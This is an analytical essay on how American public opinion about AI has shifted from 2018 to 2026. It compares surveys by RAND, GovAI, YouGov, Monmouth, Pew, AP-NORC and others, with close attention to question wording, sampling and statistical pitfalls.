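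In March and April 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). More than half of those who chose another option picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. Private firms and the U.S. government had moderate support.

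Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but respondents could also have chosen it because they distrusted every option. The list had no "don't know" option to separate these two groups. It also left out universities and scientific organizations, which people had trusted relatively highly in 2018.

Respondents preferred partnerships even though they cared a great deal about national leadership. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least a 6, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Those more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the U.S. government or private firms.

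The RAND results can't show whether trust in any institution rose or fell after 2018, because Zhang and Dafoe let people express confidence in several organizations, while RAND made respondents choose one. A person could have a fair amount of confidence in the federal government and still choose a partnership that included it.

Other recent surveys suggest that distrust persists. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy organization Fathom, reports that confidence in traditional institutions to govern AI did not improve between its 2024 and fall 2025 surveys. In a later set of forced choices, 49% chose international coordination on artificial general intelligence and 41% chose the United States keeping full control of its own path. Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of the nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed by Anthropic, an AI developer, trusted AI companies to make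 key decisions about the technology. Trusting companies to make key decisions is a stronger form of trust than having a fair amount of confidence in them, so this result doesn't mean that trust in companies fell from 42% to 15%.

### The U.S.-China arms race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether different messages could change opinions about military AI. All 2,000 respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

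- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo by a National Security Council official.
- The war-risks group read that the two countries might deploy military AI they could neither understand nor control, causing catastrophic accidents. The text ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
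- The common-humanity group read the same paragraph about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and his hope that it could be used for good.

Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

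| Group | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe wrote that it decreased agreement by 27%. The share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%, so the 27% can't refer to percentage points.

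The 27% appears to be the relative fall in the average score. The topline results, with "don't know" answers filled in, give averages of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risks group, a fall of 27% using the unrounded averages. But a percentage change in this score means little, because zero on the scale is the code for a neutral answer. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of about 5%.

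With the message, disagreement with military investment rose from 14% to 20%, a larger change than the three-point drop suggests. Even so, the effect could be due to chance, because testing three messages on two statements gave six chances for a significant difference to appear. A rough calculation that ignores the survey weights gives a p-value of about 0.02, but a standard correction for six comparisons would require a value below 0.01.

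Another reason to doubt the war-risks effect is that the common-humanity group read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, yet its support for military AI was almost identical to the control group's. If the effect was real, it probably came from Musk's mention of a world war rather than the explanation of how a race could go wrong.

Most people did not see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. The correlation between their answers on the two policies was −0.05, so a person's view of one barely predicted their view of the other. In the war-risks group the correlation was −0.12, a slightly stronger sign of a trade-off but still very weak. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that future messages explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

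## What can the survey show about opinion after ChatGPT?

The 2018 survey can measure a change in opinion only where a later poll asks the same question, offers the same answers and samples people in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between the two results may come from different polling methods rather than a change in opinion. Zhang and Dafoe ran into this problem when they extended the National Science Foundation's series on automation and jobs.

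The Foundation had asked whether "computers and factory automation" would create more jobs than they eliminated, while Zhang and Dafoe asked about "automation and AI". Agreement was 12 percentage points lower than in the Foundation's last survey, in 2003, and "don't know" answers were 18 points higher. Zhang and Dafoe gave three possible reasons. AI could affect more of the economy than factory automation, so people may have been less sure about it. The Foundation had polled by telephone and YouGov polled online, and some studies, though not all, have found more "don't know" answers in online surveys. The third possibility was that people had actually changed their minds.

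Much of the fall in agreement disappears when "don't know" answers are excluded. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls, gives the 2018 result as 27% agreeing and 49% disagreeing, which implies about 39% and 55% in 2003. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement therefore fell from about 41% to 36%, half the published drop. This smaller drop could still be a real change, but a new topic and a new interview mode could easily produce it too.

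Zhang and Dafoe did rule out one other explanation, the time frame. The old question didn't specify one, so they asked some respondents about the next 10, 20 or 50 years and others without specifying a period. The answers didn't differ significantly.

### The careful-management question

The closest repeat of a 2018 question asks whether AI "requires careful management". It first appeared in the European Union's Eurobarometer in 2017, and Zhang and Dafoe borrowed it. YouGov put it to 4,000 American adults for GovAI and several partner institutions between January 17 and February 8, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported the answers that April in *Preliminary Survey Results*. The statement, the answer options and the definition of AI matched those of 2018, and YouGov used nearly the same matching and weighting. The table's "tend to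 agree" and "don't know" shares are calculated from the other published figures.

| Answer | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Totally agree | 52% | 71% |
| Tend to agree | 31% | 20% |
| Disagree | 5% | 3% |
| Don't know | 12% | 6% |

Total agreement in 2018 is 83% here and 82% in the original report. The original figure combined three wordings (about AI, about robots, and about both), while the 83% is probably for the AI wording alone.

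Sampling error is too small to explain the increases. About 660 people saw each wording in 2018, so the margin of error is roughly 3 points for the 8-point rise in agreement and 4 points for the 19-point rise in total agreement.

The 8-point rise in agreement is partly due to a 6-point fall in "don't know" answers. Among people with an opinion, agreement had little room to grow and rose only from 94% to 97%. The strength of their agreement changed much more, with the share who totally agreed rising from 59% in 2018 to 76% in 2023.

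Europe shows a similar pattern. Agreement rose from 88% in 2017 to 92% in 2023, and the share who totally agreed rose from 53% to 68%. But this comparison is looser because the surveys differed. The 2017 Eurobarometer asked almost 28,000 people across the EU about "robots and artificial intelligence" together. In 2023, a different firm, Deltapoll, asked about AI alone in ten countries, including the United Kingdom.

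The treatment of careless respondents also changed. Zhang and Dafoe kept everyone in the analysis, while Dreksler and colleagues removed people who failed both of their attention checks. In the United States, these removals can't have mattered much. YouGov matched 4,095 respondents down to 4,000. If the 95 left out include everyone who failed, agreement would still have been about 89% with all of them counted as not agreeing.

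In Europe, the rule removed 1,150 of 10,500 people. If only half of them would have agreed, keeping them would have put agreement at about 87%, slightly below the 2017 figure. The rise in total agreement is safer. Even if none of the excluded Europeans totally agreed, the share would have been about 61%, still well above 53%. (These calculations ignore the survey weights.)

A more basic objection is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The effect can be large in polls about AI. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked people in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

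Dreksler and colleagues accept that the careful-management question invites agreement, but argue that the increase still points to a shift in opinion because the wording stayed the same. This is right if people were as inclined to agree in 2023 as in 2018. The argument is weaker for people who moved out of the "don't know" group. Someone who had barely heard of AI in 2018 could comfortably say so, but once AI was in the news, agreeing with a sensible-sounding statement may have been easier than admitting to having no view. The move from "tend to agree" to "totally agree" is harder to explain this way.

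It is also hard to know what people meant when they agreed that AI requires careful management. People who want AI companies to test their products and people who want the technology banned can both agree with that statement.

Two surveys five years apart also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because opinion may have shifted at any time after June 2018. In a Monmouth University poll in late January 2023, only 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems. The 2023 survey came too early to reflect most of what people later learned by using chatbots.

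### The people who answered twice

Of the 4,000 Americans in the 2023 survey, 775 had also taken part in 2018. This re-contact panel can show how many people changed their minds in each direction, which two separate samples can't. An 8-point rise in agreement could mean that 8% of people came to agree and nobody stopped agreeing, or that 14% came to agree and 6% stopped. The first would suggest a steady shift in one direction, and the second that many people had no settled opinion. Because the same people answered both times, changes within the panel also can't be explained by differences between YouGov's 2018 and 2023 volunteers.

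The 775 people who answered again are 39% of the original sample, and people who keep answering polls for five years may be unusual. Only about a third of them would have seen the AI wording in 2018, but this matters less because the three wordings produced such similar answers.

The April 2023 post reported only the careful-management question. Dreksler and colleagues left the panel comparison and people's expectations about AI's effects over the coming decades for a fuller report.

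The forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be difficult to repeat even with identical wording. Asking again in 2026 about "10 years" would move the target from 2028 to 2036, while asking about 2028 would shorten the forecast to less than two years. The definition would also shift, because it refers to tasks that are economically relevant "today". Part of any change in the forecasts would therefore come from the later survey date rather than from a change in opinion.

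### Why other polls can't be set beside the 12%

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction from AI several times in 2023, and the share who were concerned ranged from negligible to nearly half. These results are not directly comparable with the 12% who chose the worst outcome of HLMI in 2018, because the questions measured different things.

| Poll | What people were asked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
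| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Which outcome they expected if HLMI could be developed | Long run | 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" |
| Public First, March 2023 | The risk that advanced AI causes extinction | 100 years | Median 1% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI would end the human race | None given | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How likely AI was to end the human race | None given | 44% said at least somewhat likely |
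| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI was to cause extinction | 10 years | 9% said at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same | 50 years | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | The probability that AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 15% |

Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" is ambiguous. People might use it to say that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all.

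The time frame also affects the answers. The share calling extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled when the period grew from 10 years to 50, and YouGov's question, which had no time limit, produced a higher figure still. The 2018 question had no time limit either, but respondents had to suppose that HLMI could be developed. Someone who thought HLMI was impossible could therefore have chosen the worst outcome in 2018 and still told a later pollster that AI would never cause extinction.

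Even two numerical estimates of roughly the same thing differed fifteenfold. Public First offered six answers, and 1% was the third-lowest. A list like this leads people to think that tiny probabilities are normal. Zhang and Dafoe's seven-band scale for forecasts started at "less than 5%", so a person who thought the risk was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 4%.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimate must be far below 15%, since they rank several other dangers above AI. The arithmetic supports this. If AI and four more likely causes each had at least a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100, and the five were independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be at most 44%, and few people live as if they believed that. But people may also have no true estimate, and give a number only because someone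 asks.

The answers a poll offers can inflate the concern it measures. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organization that favors caution about AI, had YouGov ask voters how concerned they were about a threat to the existence of the human race. Three of the four answers expressed concern ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat"), and 76% of voters chose one of them. The 46% in YouGov's own polling combined "very" and "somewhat" concerned. AI Impacts also warns that Public First and Rethink Priorities may have agendas, though between them they published the lowest and highest medians in the table.

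Naming AI in a survey question may affect how much concern people report. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI. Yet it was lower than the 46% that YouGov had found for AI three years earlier, although other measures of worry mostly rose over that period.

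AI's rank among other dangers depends less on wording. At least up to 2023, Americans ranked AI below most other threats in four surveys with different lists and questions. It was near the bottom of 15 global risks in GovAI's 2018 survey. In 2023 it came seventh of nine possible causes of extinction in YouGov's poll, sixth of seven worries in Public First's and last of the five specific causes in Rethink Priorities'.

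### Better baselines

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for GovAI, lists a lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main gaps, although it drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies carried out between 2014 and 2023. It found mixed evidence on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative about AI. Our World in Data also calls comparable long-run data rare. It follows two YouGov series, one on whether workers fear that automation will take their jobs and the other on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

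Monmouth University's polling on fear of an AI catastrophe goes back further than GovAI's. In January 2023, Monmouth repeated several questions from its 2015 poll.

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI as an existential threat | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| AI will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| AI will hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |

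Only the answer about an existential threat changed much. If people had become more pessimistic about AI in general, the other three answers should have changed too. Monmouth's figures suggest that fear of an existential threat grew separately from expectations about jobs and daily life, and that much of the public was already pessimistic about those in 2015.

Monmouth's polls are a more reliable guide to how opinion changed than to what it was in any one year. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents in 2023 expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question less than three months later, without that description, and got 48%. It suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people think of hostile machines. Monmouth used the phrase in both years, which keeps its effect on the trend roughly constant.

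A survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, provides a baseline closer to the release of ChatGPT. It polled 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. Over those 18 months, people came to see AI as more threatening, and support grew for banning technologies related to sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences. Other causes had less time to affect opinion than in GovAI's five-year interval, and the second round came after months of heavy publicity about chatbots. But many of the questions concern sentience, which Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about.

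The Sentience Institute also asked in its 2023 surveys when human-level AI would arrive. The median guess was five years, or 2028, and people in 2018 had given about even odds that it would arrive by that same year. The match probably isn't evidence of a stable forecast, because the 2023 median leaves out everyone who said "never", and people in 2023 named a number of years instead of rating the chance by a given date.

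### Opinion in late 2026

By 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 63%, for February. Both organizations recruit their panels by random sampling rather than relying on volunteers.

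Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about the pace of AI development, so the 2018 survey can't show how far the view that it is too fast has spread. The nearest earlier figures are from the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, in which 49% said the pace was too fast and 30% said it was fine. In Pew's poll, the share saying "too fast" was 14 points higher, and the share saying the pace was fine was down to 19%. The 14-point rise is large enough to suggest a real change, even allowing for different samples and wording.

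Concern about survival was higher still. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The word "concerned" is ambiguous here, as it was in YouGov's question, and "could potentially" makes the statement easier to accept. The poll also followed a wave of public warnings about AI. Asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

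The warnings don't seem to have changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. In the same poll, 53% thought it would do them more harm than good day to day and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March.

Polls that ask a different question can still find more optimism than pessimism. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) asked about AI in science and technology. In that survey, 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Majorities also agreed that it would have unintended harmful outcomes (70%) and unintended valuable ones (52%). Someone could therefore cite a poll from that summer to argue either that Americans had turned against AI since 2018 or that they hadn't.

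The 2018 survey's differences between groups are easier to compare with later surveys than its headline percentages are, because everyone within a survey answers the same question. In Zhang and Dafoe's regression, Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, and AI Impacts still found Democrats more optimistic in September 2023. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

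YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* tracks answers to a single question. Liberals were slightly less likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI would end the human race in 2023, by 42% to 45%. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Politics may explain part of this divergence, since only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and some Democrats may have been judging the government as much as the technology. The gap was smaller on a different question in an Economist/YouGov poll a few months earlier, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

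Age differences may be changing too. In 2018, adults under 38 supported AI more than middle-aged people did. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that young adults have become more worried and less excited. Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 release describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs.
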